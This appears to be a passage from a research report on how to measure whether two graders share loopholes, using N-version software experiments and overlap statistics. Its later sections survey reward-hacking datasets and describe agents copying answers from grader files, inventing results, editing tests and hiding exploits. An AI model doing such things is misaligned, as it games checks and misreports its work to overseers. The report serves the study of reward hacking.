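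The right way to match failures depends on what the system does when its programs disagree. The A310's flap control disconnects when its two programs differ, and backup procedures let the aircraft fly on safely. A Swedish railway system with two programs turned its signals red when they disagreed. In systems like these, different wrong answers do much less harm than identical ones, so it makes sense to count only identical ones. If the system has to produce an answer, every case where a majority of its programs fail on the same input matters.

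One version of Joseph's objection could be settled with data. Suppose program A is wrong only in result 5, program B only in result 9, and program C is right throughout. If the voter compares complete sets of 241 results, all three differ and there is no majority. If it votes on each result separately, B and C outvote A on result 5, A and C outvote B on result 9, and the output is correct. Voting on complete sets could therefore have made the 1986 programs look worse than they were. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote result by result and report that the outcome did not change, so the failures that defeated the vote must have involved the same results.

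When a result can only be yes or no, two wrong answers are always the same. The objection therefore doesn't apply to graders that only pass or fail a submission, since two graders that both wrongly accept it have made the same error. Wrong answers can differ when graders award partial scores or report which requirements were met. Two graders might then both overrate a submission but credit it for different things, and an item-by-item vote could catch the error.

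### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then published a full analysis of the faults in the 27 programs, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. But some coincident failures came from apparently unrelated errors. The paper attributes these failures to special cases in the input space that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

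It presents a formal model of the effect, which Knight and Leveson describe informally in their reply. They were puzzled to find that faults in unrelated parts of two programs caused failures on the same inputs. This happens because each input sends a program through a particular sequence of statements, which computes some function. Two programs fail together when both of their sequences compute the wrong function for that input, regardless of where the faulty statements are.

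For example, suppose two of the radar points coincide. One program might divide by the distance between them while calculating a circle, and another might fail to handle the undefined angle at that point. Inputs with coincident points can trigger both mistakes, even though they occur in different conditions and a programmer reading the code would have no reason to link them.

Under the repair test, these would be two separate defects, as in the customer-records case. The 1986 programs contain real cases of this kind, which the programmers did not create on purpose. Brilliant and colleagues also conclude that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have made much difference, which counts against the claim that a stricter process would have prevented the coincident failures.

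### The 2026 repetition

Ron and colleagues gave the same requirements document to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs, and 27 of the 48 never failed.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
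| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | 115 |
| Observed divided by expected | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Mean failures per million, majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Writing programs in different languages did little to make them fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between two programs' lists of passes and failures. The correlation equals 1 when both programs fail on exactly the same inputs, and it is defined only if each program fails at least once. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that met this condition, 81 had a correlation of 1.

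Most of the agreement came from one geometry error. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 5.05. If the permitted radius is 2, a program with this error reports that the points don't fit.

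This error probably accounts for most of the coincident failures. Each language on its own had 419, and the three languages together had 429, so the 419 inputs must be largely the same in all three. Ron and colleagues report 121 pairs of programs in perfect agreement, 81 of them across languages. Sixteen programs with identical failures would form 120 pairs, and 80 of those would be across languages if four of the programs are in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. The remaining pair, one Pascal program and one Python program, would supply the 10 inputs that appear in the combined count but in none of the single-language counts. The weaker correlations indicate that two more programs fail on the 419 inputs and also on others.

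The voting results allow a check on this reconstruction. If 18 programs share one set of 419 failures and a separate pair shares 10, then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would contain at least two of the 18 and fail on 419 inputs. Another 46 would contain the separate pair and fail on 10. The average over all groups would be 130.99 failures, the same as the average the paper reports.

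A single set contains 98% of the coincident inputs. The Rust programs failed only on the two conditions with the circles, which links that set to the circle error. The data contain 429 coincident failures but probably only two distinct mistakes. Under Knight and Leveson's rule, which counts a mistake again for each program and each condition, the circle error alone would count as between 18 and 36 faults, depending on whether each program used one piece of code for both conditions.

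This also affects how to read the z-statistics. The value is 29 for all 48 programs and 253 for the 13 Pascal programs, although both rest on almost the same inputs. The Pascal programs failed rarely, so only 2.7 coincident failures were expected among them. In the full set, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected. Without that program, the observed count would still be 429, but its ratio to the expected count would rise from 3.7 to about 14. And because one mistake caused nearly all the coincidences, they are much weaker evidence than 419 unrelated ones would be. Shape of Code reports slightly different counts for each language, between 424 and 426, but these don't change the conclusion.

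The students' programs had the higher ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, so by that measure they were more strongly correlated. Yet taking a majority vote of three programs cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and only three for the agents'. The students' coincident failures were spread over many combinations of programs, whereas more than a third of the agents' programs contained the same error. As a result, nearly a third of all groups of three agents' programs had that error in at least two of them. Someone choosing graders for a vote would learn more from how the failures are shared among programs than from the ratio.

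Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which is doubtful for the circle error. The condition, whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, is clear enough, and the programs solved a different problem. The explanation better fits a smaller group of failures, in the conditions about angles. The specification's glossary allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison function rounds to six significant digits, so the two measurements can fall on different sides of a threshold. Matched by loophole, the angle failures therefore count as one mistake in the specification, while the circle error is the same mistake made many times.

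### Grouping programs by how they fail

Van der Meulen, Bishop and Revilla (2004), in *An Exploration of Software Faults and Failure Behaviour in a Large Population of Programs*, studied a much larger collection, around 29,000 C programs submitted to a programming-contest website for the same short problem. They put programs in the same class if they behaved identically on the test inputs. Anyone looking for the cause of a failure can then read a few programs from each class instead of the whole collection.

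Such a class is a stricter match than a shared input because the programs have to agree on every input. But it can separate programs that contain the same mistake. It would group the sixteen agents' programs with identical failures but leave out the two that seem to fail on the same 419 inputs and on others. It would also separate two programs from 1986 that failed 231 and 37 times because of the same oversight. To avoid this, a researcher can look for classes whose failures are a subset of another class's and check whether the programs share a mistake.

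### From random inputs to optimisers

The gap between counting inputs and counting defects should also appear in graders, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the programs being missile software. The size of the effects may not carry over, since the student and agent experiments used the same short numerical problem. A ratio of 4 or 10 on that problem doesn't predict the ratio for test suites or reward models.

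The experiments also counted errors in both directions. A grader can wrongly accept or wrongly reject, but only a wrong acceptance can be an exploit. For example, the programs with the circle error could be used to grade drawings. If a drawing earned reward for having three points that don't fit inside the circle, a system could exploit the error by drawing flat triangles. If it earned reward for points that do fit, the same error would only cause the programs to reject good drawings. A study of graders should therefore separate the two kinds of error before calculating overlap.

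The biggest difference between these experiments and reward training is where the inputs came from. Knight and Leveson generated theirs at random, following a profile they considered realistic for the application, and Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly at random. The circle error appeared on 419 inputs in a million, or 0.04%. If flat triangles earned reward, training would make them more common, and the failure rate could approach 100% even if the graders stayed the same.

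The 2026 voting results look much less reassuring when measured by the share of groups with any failure. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures by two thirds, but 32% of the groups still failed on at least one input, compared with 44% of single programs. This share is more relevant than the average because an optimiser needs only one kind of input that works. Even the 32% may be too low, because a million random inputs can miss a failure that a search would find.

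How easily a search could find a failure depends on more than how often it appears at random. Flat triangles are easy to describe, so a system that found one could easily produce others. Four programs contained the same cosine mistake, but it affected only borderline comparisons, and the programs seldom failed on the same ones. An optimiser would probably find it harder to learn a rule that exploited all four.

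## How does the choice of categories change the measured overlap?

In an invented example, a researcher runs two graders, A and B, on 1,000 submissions that do not solve the task. A passes 40 of them, and B passes 50, including 4 that A also passes.

The researcher then sorts the submissions into 12 behaviours. A behaviour counts as working on a grader if the grader passes at least one submission that shows it. Behaviours 1 to 5 work on A, and behaviours 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 work on B.

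Finally, the researcher traces the behaviours to six loopholes, which group them as {1, 2, 5}, {3, 8}, {4, 6}, {7}, {9, 10} and {11, 12}. Grader A has the first three loopholes, and grader B has the first four. Neither has the last two, which the researcher knows from other graders.

The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one list. The table compares it with the number of shared items expected by chance, which is A's count times B's count divided by the size of the catalogue.

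| | Inputs | Behaviours | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the catalogue | 1,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Grader A | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Grader B | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| Shared | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Jaccard index | 4/86 = 5% | 3/8 = 38% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Shared items expected by chance | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Observed divided by expected | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Highest possible value of that ratio | 20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Probability of sharing at least this many by chance | 13% | 50% | 20% |

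The Jaccard index rises at each step, from 5% to 75%, while the ratio of observed to expected overlap falls from 2 to 1.2 and then rises to 1.5. The ratios are hard to compare because they have different maximums. Two graders cannot share more items than the shorter list contains, so the ratio cannot exceed the size of the catalogue divided by the length of the longer list. The loophole ratio of 1.5 is at its maximum, while the input ratio of 2 is a tenth of its maximum.

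The last row gives the probability of at least this much overlap if each grader's items were drawn at random from the catalogue. These probabilities are exact because the counts are too small for the z-statistic used in the missile experiment. None is low enough to reject independence. For loopholes, even complete overlap would not have been enough, since B would have all three of A's loopholes by chance one time in five.

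The example assumes that each submission shows one behaviour and that each behaviour uses the same loophole in both graders. With real graders, the same behaviour can use a different loophole in each, as in the customer-records case, and matching by loophole then lowers the overlap.

### What merging does

When every category at one level fits inside a category at the next, moving up a level merges categories. Merging can raise the share of A's exploits that have a match in B, but never lower it. An exploit of A has a match if B has at least one exploit in the same category. Two exploits that share a category before a merger still share one afterward, so no matches are lost, and the number of A's exploits stays the same.

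If A's 40 passes in the example divide evenly among its five behaviours, 10% of them have a match by input, 60% by behaviour and 100% by loophole. A single category such as "takes advantage of a weak check" would also give 100%, so a high share means little unless the categories are narrow.

The proof works only if the researcher counts individual exploits. A count of categories can fall. If A has categories a, b and c and B has a, b and d, they share two of four, a Jaccard index of 1/2. Merging a with b leaves them sharing one of three, an index of 1/3. The effect of a merger depends on which graders show the two categories:

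| Categories merged | Change in shared | Change in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that both graders show | −1 | −1 | Falls, unless it was 100% |
| One that both show and one that a single grader shows | 0 | −1 | Rises |
| One that only A shows and one that only B shows | +1 | −1 | Rises |
| Two that only A shows, or two that only B shows | 0 | −1 | Rises, unless it was zero |
| Any category and one that neither shows | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |

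In the worked example, merging behaviours 1 and 2 lowers the index from 3/8 to 2/7. Adding behaviour 5 to them raises it to 2/6, and merging 3 with 8 raises it to 2/5. Merging 4 with 6, the last merger that matters, raises it to 3/4. Most of the difference between the behaviour and loophole figures therefore comes from the decision to merge 4 with 6. Behaviour 4 works only on A and behaviour 6 only on B, so the case for matching them depends entirely on the researcher's explanation of why each one works. Someone who thought they used different loopholes would report an overlap of 40% instead of 75%.

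Chance overlap also tends to rise as the catalogue shrinks. If A's and B's categories are independent, the share of A's categories that B also has should be about equal to B's share of the whole catalogue. In the example, B's share is 5% for inputs, 50% for behaviours and 67% for loopholes. Merging two categories that B has is an exception, because it slightly reduces B's share.

The usual reason for the rise is that a large category has more chances to contain at least one success. If each of its m submissions gets past a grader with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one does is

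1 − (1 − p)^m

Grader B passes 5% of submissions. If it passed them at random, a category of 10 submissions would have a 40% chance of containing at least one success, and a category of 83, a twelfth of the pool, would have a 99% chance. If both graders passed submissions at random, nearly all 12 behaviours would count as working on both, and the Jaccard index would be about 95%. The example avoids this only because each grader's passes fall in a few behaviours. With real data, it would be safer to require more than one success before counting a behaviour as working, or to compare the share of each behaviour's submissions that each grader passes.

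### The same problem in geography

Geographers often have to work with totals for counties or districts, and their results similarly depend on where the boundaries lie. According to Wong's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004), Gehlke and Biehl discovered parts of the problem in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979. The units are "modifiable" because many boundaries are artificial and officials can redraw them.

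UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, an entry in a reference work for geographers, distinguishes two effects. Scale effects appear when one set of units nests inside another, as counties do inside states. Zoning effects appear when two maps have the same number of units but different boundaries.

The scale effect can be very large. One correlation that Robinson published in 1950 was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among US states and 0.946 among the larger census divisions. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter that cites these figures, also measured the zoning effect. It used artificial data for the 99 counties of Iowa, in which two variables had a correlation of 0.35, the same as in Openshaw and Taylor's real data. A program merged neighbouring counties at random 1,000 times for each number of zones. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 with 45 zones,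 and from −0.76 to 0.90 with 10 zones. The author picked this pair of variables because its range was among the widest. Even for this pair, most maps gave less extreme results, and the standard deviation with 10 zones was 0.26.

The zoning effect also appears in the worked example. Suppose another researcher groups the same 12 behaviours into loopholes as {1, 2, 3}, {4, 9}, {5, 10}, {6, 11}, {7, 12} and {8}. There are still six loopholes, with the same group sizes as before. A still has three and B still has four, so the number of shared loopholes expected by chance is still two. But the graders now share only one, so the Jaccard index falls from 75% to 17%, and the ratio of observed to expected falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Fixing the number of categories in advance would not have prevented this.

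Real coders have less freedom than this because they need a reason to group two behaviours. They can still disagree widely: one coder could count the mathematics judges' 14 kinds of empty answer as 14 loopholes and another as one.

*The modifiable areal unit problem in political science* recommends using theory to justify the unit, and checking the results across several units if theory can't justify a single one. For graders, the justification would come from the purpose of the study. A study of voting can count inputs and ignore the other columns of the table, but a study of engineers' mistakes may have several reasonable ways to group the loopholes. It would then be best to calculate the overlap under each grouping and report the range.

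### The missing cell

To test whether two graders fail independently, a researcher needs four counts. Let a be the number of items that work on both graders, b the number that work only on A, c the number that work only on B, and d the number that work on neither. In these terms, the chance overlap is

(a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

A fixed pool of submissions gives all four counts, but a list of discovered exploits or loopholes gives only the first three because it can't include any that no one has found.

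Usability researchers have the same difficulty. In *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Lewis and Sauro describe two evaluators who looked for usability problems in the same product. One found 14 problems and the other found 17, including 10 that both found. The number of problems neither evaluator found, d, is always recorded as zero, so Lewis and Sauro measure agreement with the Jaccard index, a/(a + b + c), where a is the number of problems both found and b and c are the numbers only one of them found. Here it is 10/21, or 48%. They use measures that correct for chance only when both people classify a fixed set of items.

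If someone treated the 21 problems as the whole catalogue anyway, the expected number in common would be 14 × 17 / 21 = 11.3, and the evaluators would seem to agree less than chance. This happens whenever d is set to zero. The expected count is then (a + b)(a + c)/(a + b + c), and it is at least as large as the observed count a because

(a + b)(a + c) − a(a + b + c) = bc

and bc cannot be negative. However similar two graders are, a catalogue made up only of the exploits found against them can never show more overlap than chance.

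The answer therefore depends on how many exploits nobody found. In the worked example, leaving out behaviours 9 to 12 raises the expected number of shared behaviours from 2.5 to 3.75, and the ratio drops from 1.2 to 0.8. If the catalogue had 24 behaviours, the ratio would be 2.4. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. That method doesn't help here because it assumes the catches are independent.

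Even with a fixed pool, the ratio depends on what the researcher puts in it. Suppose the researcher adds 1,000 blank files, which both graders reject. The expected number of shared inputs falls from 2 to 1, so the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, although the graders have not changed. The Jaccard index stays at 4/86 because it ignores items that work on neither grader. Because padding a pool with submissions that both graders reject makes any two graders look more closely related by this ratio, the ratio is informative only if the study describes its pool.

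For behaviours and loopholes, a researcher can build the catalogue before testing either grader, for example from exploits that worked on other graders for similar tasks. This makes d meaningful, but the independence test then applies only to weaknesses already known from elsewhere.

### Some mistakes are easier to make

The expected counts so far assume that every category is equally likely to work on a given grader. This is rarely true, and assuming it usually makes graders look more closely related than they are.

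Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, gives a simple model of the effect. There is a fixed list of mistakes that a programmer might make. Each of two teams makes mistake i with probability s(i), and neither team influences the other. The average number of mistakes in one program is the sum of the s(i), and the average number in common is the sum of their squares. Bishop measures overlap by dividing the second by the first:

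β = Σs(i)² / Σs(i)

Suppose there are 10 possible mistakes and each program contains two on average. If the mistakes are equally likely, each s(i) is 0.2, β is 0.2, and two programs share 0.4 mistakes on average. Now suppose instead that two of the mistakes have probability 0.8 each and the other eight have probability 0.05 each. Each program still contains two mistakes on average, but β is 0.65 and two programs share 1.3 mistakes on average. A researcher who assumed equal probabilities would find more than three times the overlap they expected, even if the teams worked independently.

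In general, the ratio of the true expected count to the count under equal probabilities is

1 + (variance of the s(i)) / (mean of the s(i))²

so any variation at all pushes it above 1. This holds if both teams find the same mistakes tempting. Bishop calls that the most pessimistic assumption. If the teams use different tools, some mistakes may be impossible for one of them, and the overlap could be lower than equal probabilities would suggest.

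To support the idea that teams make mistakes independently, Bishop cites the 27 missile programs from 1986. With 45 possible faults and an average of 1.67 per program, the model predicts that about five programs will have no faults, and six had none. But this only tests whether one programmer's faults tend to occur together, not whether two programmers' faults are unrelated.

Two graders are too few to estimate the s(i). With 20 graders for the same task, a researcher could estimate each s(i) from the share of graders with that loophole, then compare a particular pair's overlap with Σs(i)² instead of the simpler formula. This would show, for example, whether two engineers from the same company share more loopholes than two engineers chosen at random.

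If 16 of 20 engineers forget to include a damaged record, the task description may have misled them, or the case may be easy to overlook. Bishop's model treats their mistakes as independent either way, so it would not show why the loophole is so common. Whatever its cause, a common loophole is a problem for someone who hoped that a second grader would catch the first one's errors. When deciding whether to recruit engineers with different backgrounds, it makes sense to remove the effect of common difficulty first, because a new engineer would probably make the same mistake.

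### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way

Research on image recognition and language models compares errors in several ways, and only some of them count two different wrong answers as a match.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and neural networks that had classified the same pictures. Their measure, error consistency, looks only at whether each answer is right. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be, by chance,

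c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With c_obs as the observed share, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is 0 when two observers' agreement is at chance level and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. For pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, it averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and the network ResNet-50. Between ResNet-50 and a network with a very different design, it was 0.71.

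In the worked example, if a grader counts as "wrong" about every item that works on it, κ is 0.05 for inputs, 0.17 for behaviours and 0.67 for loopholes. Both κ and the ratio of observed to expected overlap correct for chance, but κ rises at each step while the ratio falls and then rises. They differ because κ measures the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible at any accuracy, while the ratio measures it against the expected count. If a study reports only one of them, that choice affects which graders look most alike.

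The four missile programs with the cosine mistake very rarely failed together because of it, so their error consistency from that mistake alone would have been close to zero. When comparing loopholes, it is therefore risky to infer, as Geirhos and colleagues do, that two systems with zero error consistency cannot be using the same strategy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, objected that error consistency treats different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that always give wrong answers score a perfect 1, even if they never give the same one. Their replacement, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers. If each model gives a single answer to questions with k options, c_obs becomes the share of questions on which the answers are the same, and

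c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

The formula for κ does not change. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if their top choices differ.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 45, each is the only one right on another 15, and both are wrong on 25. Error consistency is 0.38 whichever wrong answers they choose. CAPA is 0.49 if they choose the same wrong answer on all 25 questions that both get wrong, and 0.06 if they never do.

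Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This doesn't require the number of questions that both got right, so the missing cell is not a problem. But it doesn't measure how often both models fail on the same question.

One study compared 71 models on a set of test results called Helm and 349 on another from the company HuggingFace. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%, because most of the HuggingFace questions had ten options instead of four. By the raw percentages, the Helm models' mistakes were more alike. Dividing by the chance rate gives 1.8 for Helm and 3.3 for HuggingFace, which makes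 the HuggingFace models look more similar. Measuring the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess gives 0.40 and 0.34, which puts Helm ahead again. The number of answer options changes the ranking in the same way as the size of the catalogue did in the worked example. The two sets also contain different models, so none of these figures isolates the effect of the options.

### Tempting wrong answers

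CAPA and the chance rates of Kim and colleagues both assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. If 80% of mistaken answers to a four-option question go to one tempting option and 10% to each of the others, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% average on Helm. Bishop's model shows the same effect with programming mistakes instead of wrong answers.

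Tempting wrong options are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law (2026)* found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. Such cases need checking by hand, since a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

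One way around the problem is to compare pairs of models with one another instead of with random choice. A tempting option attracts all the models, so it can't easily explain why some pairs agree more than others. Kim and colleagues found that on HuggingFace, after allowing for accuracy, models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic design. On Helm, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Tempting options alone are very unlikely to produce that much agreement. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their measure.

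When graders can only pass or fail a submission, any two that are both wrong have given the same wrong verdict, so there are no different wrong answers to distinguish. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA reduces to error consistency in this case. The distinction still matters for a judge that has no answer key and relies on its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues point out that such a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose that two judges would both be wrong on 20% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. A submission that matches their shared wrong answers can then get past both judges on 12% of the questions. Counting every question that both judges got wrong would overstate this share as 20%.

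### Merging the possible verdicts

Some graders return several verdicts, such as "fail", "partial credit" and "full credit", and a researcher may want to merge two of them before comparing graders. Cohen's kappa is the general form of the κ above, for two observers who sort the same items into any number of categories. In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) proves that, apart from trivial cases, any table with at least three categories contains a pair of categories whose merger raises kappa and another pair whose merger lowers it.

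In Warrens's example, 200 pairs of parents chose which of three personality types best described their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49. Merging types 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.31, while merging types 2 and 3 raises it to 0.56. A merger raises kappa if the observed rate of confusion between the two categories, divided by the rate expected from chance, is higher than the same ratio for all disagreements together. The ratio for all disagreements is 0.51. For types 1 and 2, the ratio is 0.36. For types 2 and 3, it is 0.89, from an observed rate of 0.08 and an expected rate of 0.09.

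Successive mergers can change kappa substantially. Warrens also analyzed a table of occupations for 3,500 British fathers and sons, which had a kappa of 0.18 with five categories. Merging the categories step by step until two remained gave 0.41 with one choice of mergers and −0.28 with another. A researcher who tried different mergers of verdicts after seeing the data could therefore make the same two graders look moderately similar or less similar than chance. Warrens cautions against choosing mergers on statistical grounds alone, because the new categories may produce higher agreement but make less sense.

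## How have studies of reward hacking decided which exploits belong together?

Several research groups have published collections of exploits sorted into categories. They designed these categories to describe hacking or to test detectors, not to compare reward specifications, so using them to compare two graders can give a misleading estimate of how much the graders' exploits overlap.

### Sorting rules in three collections

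Bercovich and colleagues gave each of their 3,632 exploits one or more of 11 labels, according to the strategy the agent used. Most labels describe behaviours. "Binary-hijacking", for example, means replacing or patching system tools, and "keyword-gaming" means inserting code that never runs, to satisfy a check that scans the program's text. The two exceptions are "constraint-loophole" and "deceptive-rationalization". The first covers any solution that satisfies the letter of the specification but not its intent, which is close to a definition of an exploit. The second applies when the agent presented its exploit as legitimate, so it describes the agent's account of the exploit rather than how the agent earned the reward. A language model sorted the runs by outcome, such as a serious exploit or a legitimate solution, and the researchers made spot checks by hand. They report no agreement figure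 for the 11 labels.

Thaman sorted exploits into six categories by applying fixed rules to the log of each run. Reading the grader's metadata counts as leakage, and changing a protected file, such as a grading script, counts as tampering. Sequence manipulation means skipping required steps, for example by producing a final report without the files it depends on. The other categories are proxy gaming (exploiting a weak parser or a stand-in measure), special-casing (tailoring the answer to visible checks) and denial of evaluation (crashing or stalling the grader). Some definitions mention a weakness in the grader, but the rules mostly detect behaviours.

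A run can trigger several of these categories. Thaman records them all and names one as primary, using a fixed order of precedence: tampering, denial of evaluation, sequence manipulation, leakage, proxy gaming, special-casing. Fixed rules always label the same log the same way, but they can miss new kinds of exploit. In a hand check of 50 flagged runs, 94% of the labels were right. The three errors were all runs that should not have counted as exploits, so the check provides little evidence about whether the rules choose the right category.

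*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) merges parts of eleven public datasets into one collection of 92,761 rows. Each row has a subcategory and one of six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. These categories group exploits partly by behaviour and partly by target, since several depend on which part of the system the agent attacked.

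Quan and colleagues wrote rules to convert each dataset's existing labels rather than classifying the runs again. One dataset, TRACE, sorts the exploits of coding agents into 54 subcategories, and the rules merge these by the first two numbers of their codes. Another, MALT, allows several labels for one run, and the rules keep whichever comes first in a fixed order. How reliable a run's category is therefore depends on which dataset it came from. People checked the labels in TRACE and MALT, a language model judged those in a third dataset, and those in a fourth were not verified.

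The sizes of these categories also reflect how the researchers built the collection. They sorted honest answers into categories too, and tried to include similar numbers of exploits and honest answers in each. Anyone measuring overlap therefore has to remove the honest answers first, and can't use the number of exploits in a category to estimate how common that kind of exploit is.

### One exploit under each scheme

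All three collections contain exploits similar to the run in which o3 copied answers from the grader's metadata file. The table shows how each scheme would classify that run and three similar exploits. Some entries come from applying a scheme's published definitions to runs its authors did not classify.

| Exploit | Bercovich and colleagues | Thaman, primary category | Quan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
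| Copies answers from a readable file | Structural-extraction | Leakage | Evaluation gaming |
| Copies answers from a readable file, then invents working to hide it | Structural-extraction, perhaps with deceptive-rationalization | Leakage | Deception |
| Reads the checker's code, skips the training and invents results | Structural-extraction, output-spoofing | Sequence manipulation | Evaluation gaming |
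| Removes a check from the test file | Probably metric-spoofing | Tampering | Reward tampering or evaluation gaming |

Bercovich and colleagues define structural-extraction as reading the verifier's source code or its answer keys. This definition puts o3's run in the same category as the run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and invented accuracy figures. Thaman puts the two runs in different categories because DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped a required step.

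Quan and colleagues put both runs under evaluation gaming, but that category also includes writing expected answers into the code, editing tests and faking timings. Their subcategories are narrower but less consistent. Runs that read the verifier have their own subcategory if they came from the CheatBench dataset, but share one with runs that copied answers if they came from Bercovich and colleagues' dataset.

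In one of Quan and colleagues' examples of deception, an agent playing the word-guessing game Wordle read the answer from a file and then made up plausible guesses. The loophole was the same as in o3's run, since both environments left the answer readable. But each row can have only one category, and Quan and colleagues put this one under deception because the agent hid what it had done. Two graders with the same loophole could therefore appear unrelated if only one of the agents hid its exploit.

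Studies classify test editing least consistently. In Countdown-Code, a dataset built around an arithmetic game, removing a check from the test file counts as reward tampering, while test modifications in TRACE count as evaluation gaming. If a researcher compared one grader's exploits from Countdown-Code with another's from TRACE, the same act would appear under different categories.

### What these rules do to an overlap figure

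In the collection by Bercovich and colleagues, 62% of the exploits carry the broad label "hollow implementation". Two exploits drawn independently at random therefore have a 38% chance of sharing that label alone. If q₁ to q₁₁ are the shares of exploits with each label, the average number of labels that two random exploits have in common is

q₁² + q₂² + … + q₁₁² = 0.59

The chance of sharing at least one label cannot exceed this average, so it lies between 38% and 59%. If a study counts any shared label as a match, unrelated exploits should match at least that often. Requiring all the labels to match would lower that chance, but it would also separate two hollow implementations if only one of them faked its output.

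The effect is larger when a researcher compares whole graders. The dataset has about 11 exploits per task, and each task has its own test suite. If the labels were assigned to exploits at random, almost every suite would have at least one hollow implementation. Only 22% of suites would have a "security-downgrading" exploit, since that label covers just 80 exploits, and about 5% of pairs of suites would share the label. Exploits of the same task probably resemble one another, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the overlap would still depend heavily on category size.

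Quan and colleagues group the 11 labels into four categories of their own and put six of them under evaluation gaming. Those six account for 5,267 of the 6,447 labels assigned, or 82%. Two assigned labels drawn at random are the same 19% of the time before the grouping, and fall into the same category 68% of the time after it, although the graders and the exploits have not changed.

A precedence rule can raise or lower the measured overlap between two graders. Suppose graders A and B both leave their answers readable, but agents can also edit A's grading script. Every exploit of A copies the answers and edits the script, while every exploit of B only copies the answers. If the researcher counts all categories, A has tampering and leakage and B has leakage, so the Jaccard index is 50%. If only primary categories count and tampering takes precedence, A has tampering and B has leakage, so the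 index is zero.

Now suppose that agents edit both scripts, but also copy answers from A and write the visible answers into their code for B. The index is 33% with all categories and 100% with only the primary ones. Thaman keeps the full list of categories for each run, which avoids the problem. The conversion of MALT keeps only one category, so a researcher would have to go back to the original dataset for the others.

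A comparison between benchmarks can also go wrong before anyone assigns a label, because the benchmarks may share tasks. Two of the five benchmarks that Bercovich and colleagues drew on have 88 tasks in common, and one of the two has only 89 tasks. Measuring the overlap between them would largely mean comparing tasks with themselves.

### Experts who wrote rewards for the same task

The studies that come closest to comparing separate specifications are older or had other aims. Each of those described below tests in some way whether a flaw recurs, but none lists the loopholes of two separately written graders and matches them one by one.

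In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, to write a reward function for the same small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

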